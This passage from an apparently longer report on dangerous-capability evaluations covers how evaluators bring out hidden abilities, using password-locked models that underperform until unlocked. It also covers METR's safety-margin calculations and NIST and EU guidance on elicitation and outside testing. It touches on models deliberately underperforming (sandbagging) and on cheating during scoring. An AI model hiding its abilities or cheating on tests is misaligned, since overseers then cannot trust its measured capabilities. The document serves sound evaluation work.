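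One harmless model also gained 10 points from such training. That is a false alarm for someone looking for deception, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may still count the gain. However, training can teach a model new skills as well as reveal ones it already has. One underperforming model scored 13 points higher on a hacking test when given the password, but about 35 points higher after training. In noughts and crosses, nearly every model approached a perfect score because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could replay the winning moves from the demonstration. A person therefore has to check that the demonstration doesn't give away the answers to the test.

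METR suggests testing an evaluation procedure by running all of it on a password-locked model. The final score should match what the model would have scored without the lock. This would also make a good exam for juniors, since the supervisor knows the right answer. But it tests only whether they can bring out an ability that some prompt would reveal, and gives little evidence of whether they would think of giving the model a debugger. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, also found that a little further training undoes ordinary password locks, so passing this exam is weak evidence that a team could recover a better-hidden ability.

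### Safety margins

None of these checks is complete, so a team can also leave a margin for error. In METR's protocol, evaluators adjust the measured score to account for possible gains from further elicitation or training, and compare the adjusted score with the danger threshold. In their final declaration, they must also state that they believe this margin is large enough.

The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report shows how METR calculated an upper limit. METR started from the measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, and projected forward to April 2026 using the past growth of OpenAI's models. It repeated this on many resamples of its data and took the 97.5th percentile, which was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured figure. METR then used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit and judged that even a model with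 that time horizon would not be capable enough to pose the catastrophic risks it was considering.

This margin mostly covers future progress and statistical error. If poor elicitation had halved the measured time horizon, it would also have roughly halved the projection, and the corrected figure of nearly 27 hours would have exceeded the limit. The forecast is hard to check because METR's later estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so much on how METR scored cheating.

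A team can't correct for poor elicitation by adding a fixed amount to every score, because how much a score understates capability differs so much between models and tasks. Suppose the danger threshold is 50% and two models both score 35%, but better elicitation would bring the first to 40% and the second to 65%. Adding 10 points would make the second model wrongly appear safe, and adding 30 would make the first wrongly appear dangerous. The team can't take the right number from the published cases either, since they probably overstate the usual underestimate.

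A team could instead record how much its experts gained each time they tried to improve on a junior's score, and use the largest gain as its margin. If the next case resembles the *n* earlier ones, the chance that its gain will exceed all of theirs is 1/(*n* + 1). That chance is 11% with eight earlier cases and 5% with 19. A new kind of model, such as o1-preview in 2024, may not resemble the earlier cases, and then the record gives little protection.

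Another option is to give the evaluators advantages that a misuser wouldn't have, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse, a larger token budget or permission to fine-tune, so that the measured score already includes some margin. A team can also set the danger threshold very low. In 2024, METR considered substantial catastrophic risk unlikely for a model that scored below one hour on its protocol, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. Current models score far above that level, so such a low threshold no longer helps with them.

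### What NIST and the EU expect

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance for technical staff. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and suggests that automated benchmark tests may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Those organisations are also the least likely to notice when a standard test has produced too low a score.

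NIST's term for elicitation is "performance optimisation". The international network's guidance builds on the NIST draft and gives outside evaluators more specific advice about it. Neither document obliges an evaluator to hold any qualification before running a test. NIST has since released another draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

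The European Union sets stricter expectations in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

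Appendix 3.2 of the code requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, which should minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods also have to match the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. Examples include fine-tuning the model and changing its computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts. This summary comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which also compares what eight companies had published about their elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several methods, but the institute found none in the reports of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

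A state-of-the-art standard is hard to meet for a team that relies on defaults, because someone has to know the current best methods. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 of the code also requires companies to have independent outside evaluators test their models. A company is exempt if its model is as safe as one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Under the second exemption, a shortage of experts could remove the outside check.

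Outside evaluators also need enough access and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper proposes three levels of access and places custom fine-tuning in the deepest, which most outside evaluators don't get. Time is often short too. AISI and the research organisation Apollo each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, a team could run the quick checks and have its expert read some failed runs, but a second team would have little time to try to beat the score.
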